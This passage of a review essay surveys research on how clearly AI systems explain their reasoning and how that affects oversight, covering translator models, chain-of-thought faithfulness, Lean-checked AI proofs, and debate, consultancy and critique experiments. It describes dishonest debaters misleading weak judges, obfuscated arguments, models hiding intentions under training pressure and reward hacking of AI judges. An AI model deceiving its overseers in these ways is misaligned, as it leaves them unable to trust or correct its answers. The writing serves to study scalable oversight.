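| Llama 2 7B with translator, grade-school problems (Kim and Lee) | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, competition problems (Lee and colleagues) | 76.2% | 77.0% |
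| Llama 3.1 8B, competition problems (Lee and colleagues) | 50.0% | 45.0% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the tax disappeared, and accuracy rose slightly on three other mathematics tests and one science test. Llama 3.1 8B had a tax of five points, although it did better than its answer-only counterpart when scored on its most common answer out of 64 attempts. Accuracy also depended on the reader. When a Llama model instead of a Qwen model finished Qwen2.5-7B's solutions, accuracy on the competition problems fell to 74.0%, below the answer-only result.

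The tax may be smaller partly because the goal was easier. Lee and colleagues rewarded reasoning that led another model to the right answer, which helps with completeness, but they included no sneaky prover and didn't train the reader to reject errors. They also measured the benefit with the same small model used in training, so it is unclear how much other readers, including people, would benefit.

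Yu and colleagues likewise found no lasting loss of accuracy when they added a reward for reasoning that stands on its own. A model could score well on this measure just by copying the question into its reasoning, but the improvement remained when they deleted such copies. In a separate experiment, they showed the model worked examples that a stronger model had written as if for a student, then trained it on answers alone. Both clarity and accuracy improved on eight tasks where its reasoning had been nearly useless to a reader. The examples may also have taught it better methods, so the higher accuracy may not be due to clarity alone.

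### Fitting an explanation to a particular reader

A reward for clarity does not require the model to form an explicit picture of its reader, but another approach is to give it one. In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) had larger models explain questions to smaller ones. On yes-or-no questions that combine several facts, the small model Flan-T5-Large scored 58% with its own explanations and up to 63% with those of a larger model in the same family. LLaMA 7B gained about eight points from the explanations of a much stronger model, LLaMA 65B. Explanations written by people helped more than those from models.

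To personalise the explanations, Saha and colleagues showed the teacher cases where a human explanation had corrected the student's mistake, along with the student's faulty reasoning. LLaMA 7B's accuracy was only 2.4 points higher than with unpersonalised explanations, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

Predicting which questions needed an explanation helped more. When the larger Flan-T5 model explained the 40% of questions where it expected to help most, its student scored 71%, better than when it explained every question. With direct information on how each explanation changed the student's confidence, the best score rose to 81%. These results overstate the method's benefit, because the choice of questions relied on the correct answers, which an overseer would not have. When the teacher used its own answers instead and explained 20% of the questions, the gain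 was at most two points. Direct information from the student still helped more than the teacher's guesses about the student, as it does when people predict what others know.

The same knowledge of a reader can do harm. When the teacher chose the questions where it expected its explanations to help least, explaining 60% of them reduced the student's accuracy to chance.

Training can use a student's reactions more thoroughly than a few examples in a prompt. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, gave a teacher model both the problem and its solution, so that it only had to explain how to get from one to the other. Its reward was

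r = r_SS − λ · r_KL

The first term, r_SS, measures the probability a student model assigns to the correct solution after reading the explanation. On its own, it would reward a teacher for just stating the solution. The second term, r_KL, is a penalty based on how much the teacher's and student's predictions of what comes next differ at each piece of the explanation. Only the teacher has the solution, so the penalty is large where a step is predictable with the solution but not without it. The penalty includes the largest mismatch as well as the average, so one huge leap still counts in a long explanation. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

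This penalty targets the curse of knowledge almost directly. The teacher has more information (I₁ in the notation of Camerer and colleagues) than the student (I₀), and it loses reward for writing as if the student had I₁.

The teacher had only 7 billion parameters, but its explanations were better training material than edited reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. Students with 7 billion parameters averaged 49.5% on three tests after training on the small teacher's explanations and 46.6% after training on R1's traces. With 1,000 training examples instead of 17,000, the scores were 47.4% and 42.4%. Even students with 32 billion parameters did slightly better with the small teacher. One of the tests has only 30 questions, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

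R1 is a far better problem solver than this teacher, which could explain well partly because it already had the solutions. The result is evidence that explaining is a separate skill from problem solving and can be trained with its own reward. It provides little evidence about whether the explanations are sound, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the supplied solution is correct. A teacher given a wrong solution would be rewarded for making it seem to follow.

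Two other methods build the reader into training. The teacher in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) must continue from a student's partial reasoning and earns a reward for reaching the correct answer. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) applies the idea to judgments about which of two images people prefer. Half of the reward for content depends on whether the answer is right, and half on how far above 50% the explanation moves a separate model's confidence in the correct image. Accuracy improved, so feedback from a reader can help outside mathematics too.

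Feedback did not help the students who guessed company earnings in Camerer and colleagues' study, but they received only eight corrections and had to work out for themselves what to do differently. A model in these experiments receives thousands of rounds of feedback, which directly change what it writes. People with years of practice and frequent reactions from learners would be a fairer test of whether feedback is much less effective in people.

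The contrast also fits Tullis and Feder's account, in which people misjudge difficulty because they lack good clues about others. A reader's success or failure with each explanation is such a clue, so a model can learn to write for a reader without becoming good at rating what that reader finds difficult.

### Whether the explanation shows why the solver answered as it did

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends with the same answer as the solver. That is enough for an overseer checking the answer, but not for one looking for improper reasons, as in the loan applicant's case. A translator could replace a bad reason with a good one and still be faithful by this definition.

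*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring the question to influence the answer through the written reasoning. Reasoning can contain everything needed to reach the answer even if the model never used it. A translation written after the solver has answered cannot have influenced that answer, so at best it accurately describes the working that did.

The solver's reasoning may not have influenced the answer either. Yu and colleagues tested this by cutting the reasoning short at different points and measuring how much the model's answer changed. After answer-only training, the cuts made little difference on 18 of the 40 tasks, which suggests that on those tasks the model had settled on its answer before writing anything. A good translator would turn such reasoning into a clear account of steps that played no part in the decision.

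Yu and colleagues were able to train a model's reasoning to have more influence on its answer. Rewarding this influence generally also made the reasoning easier for a reader to use, and rewarding ease of use generally increased the influence. However, Kirchner and colleagues warn that pressure on a model's reasoning may teach the model to hide its intentions, which is one of their arguments for a separate translator. An overseer could use the translation to check the answer and keep the unaltered reasoning to look for improper reasons.

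Another test of an explanation is whether a reader can use it to predict what the model would do if the question changed. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning that passes this test. They add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer. The reasoning should cite the hint as an influence if, and only if, the hint changed the model's answer. A second model reads the reasoning and predicts what the first model would answer without the hint.

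Training raised that reader's score by about 35 points on a scale that penalises both missed influences and false alarms. Accuracy rose by only two points on more general changes to the question, such as asking for the least likely option instead of the most likely. The improvement did not carry over to hints that pointed away from an answer instead of towards one. Larger models were no more faithful before this training, but they gained more from it. The readers were very large models, so these results don't show whether a weaker overseer could make the same predictions.

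## Understanding, being convinced, and checking

An overseer who accepts an answer may understand why it is right, may only feel convinced, or may have checked it without understanding it. Discussions of oversight often treat these states as the same, but each has its own test. An overseer who understands an answer can usually solve a changed version of the problem. One who is convinced reports high confidence. One who has checked the answer has run a procedure that a wrong answer would probably have failed.

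Understanding a proof, being convinced by it and checking it can occur separately, even in school algebra. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. This is never negative when x is at least −1, because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1) and neither factor is negative. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a deliberately faulty proof of the same fact. The proof relies on the incorrect factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and the false claim that neither factor is negative.

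Suppose one overseer reads the faulty proof, finds it neat and reports 95% confidence. A second runs a computer check on a valid proof without reading it, and a third works out the correct factorisation. All three accept the claim, which is true, so their verdicts don't distinguish them.

A follow-up question is whether q(x) = x³ + x² − x − 1 is also never negative when x is at least −1. The overseer who understood the original proof factorises q(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², sees that the sign now depends on x − 1, and answers no. The one who relied on the computer has to run another check. The one who believed the faulty proof would probably repeat its reasoning and answer yes, which is wrong because q(0) = −1.

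### Conviction without understanding

People often think they know how something works until they have to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they measured it. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Then they rated their understanding again.

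People rated their understanding lower after they wrote the explanations than before. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, which suggests that the drop was not only the modesty that any difficult test might produce. Researchers have found the illusion in experts as well as novices.

Nobody had explained a zip to these participants before their first rating. An overseer has just read an explanation, which may make the illusion worse. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that learners are especially likely to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them. They can follow what happens and assume that they also know why. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people who trust a source's authority may mistake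 a shallow explanation for a deep one, and lists AI among the sources people rely on. An easy precaution would be to have overseers write out the argument in their own words before they report their confidence.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can judge answers from a model that they know is usually right. It started from an encouraging 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues. In that experiment, people who could question a language model did better on difficult questions than people or the model did alone. Questioning the model seemed to help people catch its mistakes.

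Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the answers to the factual questions and found that people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. A replication of the experiment showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. A lawyer who did this on a quiz about law and medicine could beat the model on law and match it on medicine without evaluating any of its arguments. That advantage shrinks as models get better at answering the questions their overseers can already answer.

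The reanalysis is suggestive, but people probably asked more questions about harder problems, which could explain why longer conversations were associated with wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues also acknowledge that their explanation doesn't account for the human advantage on a separate reading comprehension test.

Their own experiments used subjects that few participants would know: medicine, two areas of law, and Lojban, an invented language. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5, and answered again. The model's answer was right for three of each person's four questions. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by copying the model every time.

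Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both options. This didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall, although it did help on the questions the model got wrong. Across both groups, people reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's answer was wrong. In 20 of those, the model had switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people did real oversight by catching the model contradicting itself, piecing the answer together from several replies, or both. But Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions may not work against a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

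In the second experiment, people had more time and better resources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they read an answer and supporting argument from GPT-4, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list did not help, as accuracy was 73% with it and 74% without it.

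In both groups, the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened among participants who could earn $15 for each correct answer.

One of the questions suggests how research can mislead people. It asked which of two Lojban sentences means "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences differ in only one word, *klaku* or *krixa*, but GPT-4's argument also translated the words they share. Someone who looks up the shared words and finds that GPT-4 translated them correctly may trust it more, even though those words don't show which sentence is correct. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they confirmed any of the model's claims.

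The experiment does not prove that seeing GPT-4's answer caused the misplaced confidence, because the same web pages might have misled people who had never seen it. Searching the web also had some value, since people moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones. But ten people who searched the web without AI help also averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment.

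Training a model on human approval can make its answers more persuasive without making them more correct.

The opposite danger to the curse of knowledge is that an explanation wrongly convinces its reader. Readers who are lost can usually tell, and can ask a question, find a more expert reader or refuse to accept the answer, but those who are wrongly convinced have no such warning and let errors through, which is a failure of soundness. People do not always notice when they are lost, since the Americans who listened to Mandarin overestimated how much they had understood. But making an explanation smoother can do harm if it removes confusion that would have made an overseer look more closely.

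### Checking without understanding

In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish logical proofs, which a mechanical procedure can verify, from intelligible proofs, which let people grasp what makes the theorem true. In the past, a proof was usually both, because people had to understand the main ideas of a very complicated proof before they could write it. With AI, a proof can now be logical without being intelligible.

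The most extreme example is Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, give four reasons for their full confidence in it:

1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib.
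2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several independently written proof checkers accepted the proof.

Nobody had to know how the proof works to do any of this.

Proof checkers can have bugs, and some people worried that an AI might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that people found a burst of such bugs in 2026, but knows of no AI agent that tried to exploit one without being asked. Breitner built one of the checkers that the community used on the Riemann proof, and it comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

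A proof with the opposite weakness, readable by people but unverified, appeared on the same day. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours, Vakil noted that readers had used AI models to find apparent problems in it.

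Mathematicians accept that Alpöge's proof is correct but still want an explanation. Torres quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that "mathematicians of course won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean". Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

Terence Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three AI-assisted results by how "digested" they are. All three had been formalized in Lean, so the ranking concerns only how well people understand them. A result about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, comes first because it has a human-readable proof. A result about the Navier–Stokes equations comes second. The general strategy of its paper is clear, but the paper still needs to be written properly. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis comes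 last. Tao expects it to take some time to digest, but notes that mathematicians can at least ask its human author for help.

Such help can be valuable. In a September phone call, Tristan Buckmaster explained to Tao the key ideas of an earlier result about fluids. Tao (2026) called this "a refreshing change from AI-based communication modalities". Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent weeks reworking the AI-assisted arguments into an acceptable form.

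### Who writes the readable version

Experts have done much of the explaining, often with help from AI. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) gave faster algorithms for two basic problems: deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. An internal model at Anthropic had found the proof, but a non-expert could not have read it. The model had left out many citations, devised parts itself that it could have taken from earlier work, and used unnecessary algebraic language.

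Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified the proof, added the background and strengthened the result. Both already knew the field well. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), from the same month, simplified the argument again.

Only some of the model's faults look like the curse of knowledge. A writer who leaves out background may be overestimating what the reader knows, but a writer who reinvents known results has overlooked something about the subject.

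The Riemann proof is also becoming shorter and easier to study. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines on 25 November, less than half a percent of the original length. It passed all of Rubinstein's checks the next day. They also posted a "readable edition" about four times as long.

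Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the proof with help from the AI systems Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide is unfinished. It reduces the central inequality to 13 hypotheses but does not fully prove any of them, and it relies on the Lean proof for some of what it needs.

The original length was partly a joke. Landymore quotes Alpöge as writing "I figured I can't produce anything readable anyway". Alpöge had first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then corrected this to 60,000.

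Readers may be able to get a clearer version by asking for one. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes a comment that most of the mathematics papers OpenAI had released were hard to read "even by experts". According to the comment, somebody asked Claude for a better-written version of one result and got it. This anecdote suggests that the original writing was worse than it had to be, but it isn't evidence that the new version was accurate or that a beginner could follow it.

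An AI explainer can also help an expert without settling whether a result is true. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, discusses an AI-written paper on how quickly computers can multiply large numbers, which contradicts a widely held belief about the fastest possible method. After discussing the new algorithms extensively with Claude, Harvey considers the result plausible but has not checked most of the details. An overseer who reported only that the result was plausible would have hidden how little of it had been checked.

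At least one website for mathematics papers has a separate label for human understanding. It hosts Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which solves a famous logic problem faster than most researchers had thought possible. An internal Claude model discovered the result, and a Lean version exists. The site labels the paper "Human understanding: some parts".

### What a computer check leaves to the reader

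Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody still has to check that the statement means what people think it means. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A version that refers to "natural numbers" looks right but is false in Lean, where 0 is a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

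No valid proof of that false version can exist, so Lean would expose the mistake. It would not object to a statement that was true but weaker than the theorem people wanted. Buzzard notes that 290 of the results OpenAI released in October came with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI had not claimed that it did.)

The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because Mathlib already contained a trusted statement of it. In a recent Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry, the essential definitions alone take about 5,600 lines. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional cases in the theorem. An overseer can skip the proof but still has to check these definitions, so a clear explanation of them would be useful.

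A written explanation can also be wrong even when the proof that comes with it passes a check. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT their faulty proof about p(x) and asked it to write that argument in Lean. It returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation. Someone who saw only that the check had passed could easily conclude that the original explanation was right.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. One step in the written paper uses four extra derivatives to bound a function, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. In another step, both the bound and the argument for it differ. The researchers argue that the Lean check confirms the theorem but that the written argument still needs ordinary review, though they do not claim it is wrong. An overseer who wants to learn from the explanation,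 or reuse one of its steps, therefore has to check the explanation as well.

### Where formal checking is available

Formal checking is now widely available in mathematics. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own results. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists major theorems with formal proofs, including the four-colour theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem. Very large proofs can still require unusual equipment. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's theorem, and Anthropic had to provide access to a machine with 96 processor cores.

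Checking is harder in areas of mathematics where Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. One attempt just to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond what Mathlib provides. The method also suits software with a precise specification. Ordinary tests are easier to run, but they cover only the cases somebody thought to try.

Most other questions can't be stated in a form that a computer can check. No Lean proof can settle whether a patient needs surgery, because the answer depends on facts about the patient and judgments about acceptable risk. Overseers can check individual claims, such as a drug dose or a quotation from a court ruling. But as with the Lojban sentences, they may confirm several claims that have no bearing on which answer is right.

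Recchia and colleagues describe an evaluator who must decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned with human goals. The evaluator may be inclined to believe the model because it is right about so much else. No proof checker can settle whether the claim is true, so the evaluator has to rely on evidence and explanations, some of which may come from the model.

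## What poor explanation does to debate and other oversight protocols

When no proof checker can settle a question, an overseer must rely partly on what the AI systems write. The argument's fourth premise is that oversight then depends on how well the systems explain, and that the usual procedures don't make up for bad explanations. The harm depends on whether explanations get worse for correct answers, incorrect answers, or both.

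### What an unclear explanation costs

Let a be the chance that a judge accepts a correct answer, and b the chance that the judge accepts an incorrect one. Good completeness means a high a, and good soundness means a low b. If half the answers are correct, the judge's accuracy is (a + 1 − b)/2.

Suppose a is 0.9 and b is 0.2 (all numbers here are invented). Accuracy is then (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. If unclear explanations lead the judge to accept only 60% of correct answers, and b stays at 0.2, accuracy falls to (0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 0.70.

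The judge accepts no more wrong answers than before, but a larger share of the answers it accepts are wrong. It used to accept 90 of 100 correct answers and 20 of 100 incorrect ones, so 18% of the accepted answers were wrong. Now it accepts 60 correct answers and 20 incorrect ones, so 25% are wrong. The judge's accuracy falls even more when the system is usually right. If 90% of the system's answers are correct, the judge's accuracy falls from 0.89 to 0.62.

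A system that misjudges its reader may explain wrong answers badly too. If that makes the judge reject more of them, b falls and accuracy partly recovers. But b can't go below zero, so with a at 0.6 accuracy can't rise above 0.80. The formula equals ½ + (a − b)/2, so accuracy depends only on the difference between a and b.

In a debate, the judge has to choose a side, so accuracy depends on how the two explanations compare. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes this with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the honest side is rated H and the dishonest side D, the honest side wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^((D − H)/400)).

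Under the Elo formula, an honest side with a 200-point lead wins 76% of the time. If both sides become less clear and lose 150 points each, the lead and the win rate stay the same. If only the honest side loses 150 points, its win rate falls to 57%. The formula understates the harm when both sides are unclear, because a judge who understood neither would have to guess.

Honest debaters might lose more clarity than dishonest ones because they have to defend the truth, which may be technical, while a dishonest debater can choose whatever story is easiest to follow. But the dishonest debater also has to defend a false story against an opponent's attack. Only experiments can show which effect is larger.

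### What questions can repair

In a consultancy, only the judge's questions can repair a bad explanation, and they help little if the judge doesn't know that something is missing.

Khan and colleagues tested this with science-fiction stories that the AI systems could read and the judges could not. The systems could quote from the story, and software marked which quotes were genuine. Human judges chose the right one of two answers 60% of the time without help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. When judges with a consultant chose wrong, it was most often because the consultant was defending the wrong answer and they failed to get the key quotes out of it.

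Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant effect when they cut consultancies and debates from three rounds to one. However, many of these tests depended on finding a passage in a story written in ordinary English. Questions might be more useful to a judge struggling with the vocabulary of algebraic number theory.

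Kenton and colleagues also looked at consultants who argue for the answer they believe, which is closer to how people use AI. Their language-model judges were about equally convinced when the consultant was right and when it was wrong. In the notation above, a and b were about the same, so the judge's verdict carried almost no information. Overall accuracy can still look respectable, because a good consultant is usually right.

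With an opponent added, the judges accepted somewhat fewer correct answers, since the opponent argued against those answers, but they rejected many more incorrect ones.

Making a consultant more persuasive can do harm. Khan and colleagues had models write up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most convincing. This selection applies the same attention to the reader that would cure the curse of knowledge, but it helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one, and the judge's accuracy fell.

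### Whether stronger debaters confuse the judge

If capable systems explain worse, judges should become less accurate as debaters become more capable. The main experiments of 2024 found the opposite.

Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 debaters based on four language models. The more persuasive a debater was, the greater its advantage when it argued for the correct answer, and judges were more accurate when two copies of a persuasive debater faced each other. The researchers had selected many of the arguments for their effect on a judge, so some of the gain came from feedback rather than capability. But the underlying model mattered more than the selection, and GPT-4-Turbo was the most persuasive.

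Kenton and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern across a wider range of tasks. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate mainly when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where debaters and judges had the same information, the choice of debating model made little difference. Debate still beat consultancy on these tasks, but gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering the question themselves.

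In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates about stories. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo, which is far more capable in general but could not read the stories. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while training consultants to persuade the same judge did not raise it.

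The training apparently taught debaters to present evidence, but taught consultants the weaknesses of one judge. By the end, debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as at the start. Consultants quoted less, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech repeated the first. Debaters who did well with the trained judge also did well with a different, untrained one (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51.

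In an experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, the judge was right 68% of the time after hearing a single consultant and 77% after a debate. When the judge saw two one-sided cases, by consultants who had never seen each other's arguments, the figure was 75%. Most of the benefit of debate therefore came from hearing a case for each answer, and surprisingly little came from refutation. A judge who sees both cases can compare them, even if neither side explains what is wrong with the other.

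Poor explanation did contribute to judges' mistakes in these debates. When Khan and colleagues read the debates that human judges had got wrong, the most common fault was a weak argument from the side with the correct answer, usually because it had chosen poor quotes. This may be the curse of knowledge, since a debater who has read the whole story may not realise which passage would convince somebody who hasn't. The debater may also just have failed to find the best passage.

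### People and weaker AI judges

Most of this evidence comes from information gaps rather than capability gaps. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on scientific and technological developments that few of them knew about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each limited to 100 words a turn, and they had no text that was hidden from the participants.

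After a debate, the share of people who chose the correct statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After a consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. Some of the debate group's gain may reflect its lower starting point, and 57.6% is still not far above guessing, so an overseer with that accuracy would be of limited use alone.

Judges' confidence helps identify the more accurate verdicts. When Carro and colleagues kept only judgments that people made with at least 75% confidence, 74% were correct. With the same cut-off, Khan and colleagues kept 65% of judgments on their story debates, and 94% of those were correct. An overseer could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest to someone with more expertise.

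AI judges benefited less reliably from the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% with no explanations to 48% with two opposing ones.

A very weak judge may do better when the two AI advisers work through their differences instead of debating. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared the two formats, using GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the advisers. The collaborative format beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but did worse by 3.7% and 2.8% with stronger ones. This is likely because weak judges can check an agreed series of steps more easily than they can decide between two sophisticated arguments. The study tested only one pair of advisers, and if advisers agreed on a falsehood, neither would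 expose it to the judge.

### One critic instead of two advocates

With critique, the judge needs to follow only one objection. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the benchmark ARC-AGI-2. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. A second copy of that model said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct.

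Their main measure, macro-F1, is the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising correct solutions and one for recognising incorrect ones. The table shows how much macro-F1 rose when a critic joined the proposer. The last two columns cover a sample of the judge's correct verdicts and show how often the judge worked something out for itself.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain from the critic (points) | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
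|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic made a significant difference for the first three pairs but not for the other two. (With simpler instructions to the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair was 7.3 points, which was still significant.) Where the critic helped, the rate at which judges endorsed wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct solutions about as often as before.

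One of the programming problems asks for a tree, a branching diagram, with n points and a given total s for the sizes of all its branches. The proposer's program treated the task as impossible only when s was less than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample cases and accepted the program. When a critic stated the correct minimum and gave a failing case, the judge confirmed that three points cannot have a total of 3, because the smallest total is 5, and rejected the program.

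A clear explanation was not always enough. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe another case in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, where the program worked for every n from 1 upwards but failed at n = 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of checks that wrongly credited the program with a special rule for n = 0, and it dismissed the objection with high confidence.

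Better writing would not have fixed that mistake, because the objection was already about as simple as it could be. Elasky and colleagues think a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks its objection rather than summarising it as testimony. Both conditions held for the first three pairs and failed for the last two, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Five pairs are also too few to establish a rule.

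Later rounds of argument rarely changed the outcome. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, the judges in the three successful pairs reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Letting an opponent restate a muddled point therefore helped little here, because a good first objection had usually settled the verdict already.

Rebuttals might still help in training, which this experiment did not cover. Carro and colleagues credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) with the first evidence that training through debate makes models less likely to win rewards by exploiting an AI judge's weaknesses. Its debates consist of a solution, a critique and a rebuttal.

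A 2022 study by William Saunders and colleagues, cited by Elasky and colleagues, found that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise but are also better critics. If models get better at criticism at least as fast as their answers get harder to criticise, greater capability need not make oversight worse. But critics can also invent problems, so a judge who believes every objection will reject good work.

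### When a little checking misleads

Checking a debater's claims as a safeguard can backfire, as a small experiment with invented worlds shows. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about a world whose description the judge could not read. The judge could ask another copy of the model whether the description supported particular statements.

With a third copy as judge, the dishonest debater won 1.9% of debates when the judge could ask no questions, 9.4% when it could ask two and 5.3% when it could ask five. In a smaller set of 39 debates with 20 questions each, the dishonest debater never won. A weaker judge, Llama 3 8B, was wrong in 18.6% of debates without questions and 26.1% with two.

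When checking misled the weaker judge, the judge had usually confirmed something true but irrelevant and then trusted the dishonest debater more. The people who looked up the wrong Lojban words may have made the same mistake. The stronger judge was more often misled by a bad reply, such as "no" to a statement that the text neither supported nor contradicted, which made the honest debater look unreliable. Judges need help choosing what to check, as the critic provided in the tree problem.

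### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate and critique both assume that somebody can find the mistake in a wrong argument. But in *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions in front of human judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was false, but could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

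They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a huge number that is known not to be prime but is extremely hard to factor. A dishonest debater who wants to show that it is prime picks a suitable number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably say which one could also factor the number.

The honest debater can offer a valid proof that the number is not prime. The dishonest one can reply that some step must be wrong, without saying which. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. But for their physics questions, they found no comparable way to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones.

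Random checks help little when a single error can make an argument fail. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it. If it took 100 flawed steps to make the argument fail, ten random checks of a failed argument would find at least one flaw about 65% of the time.

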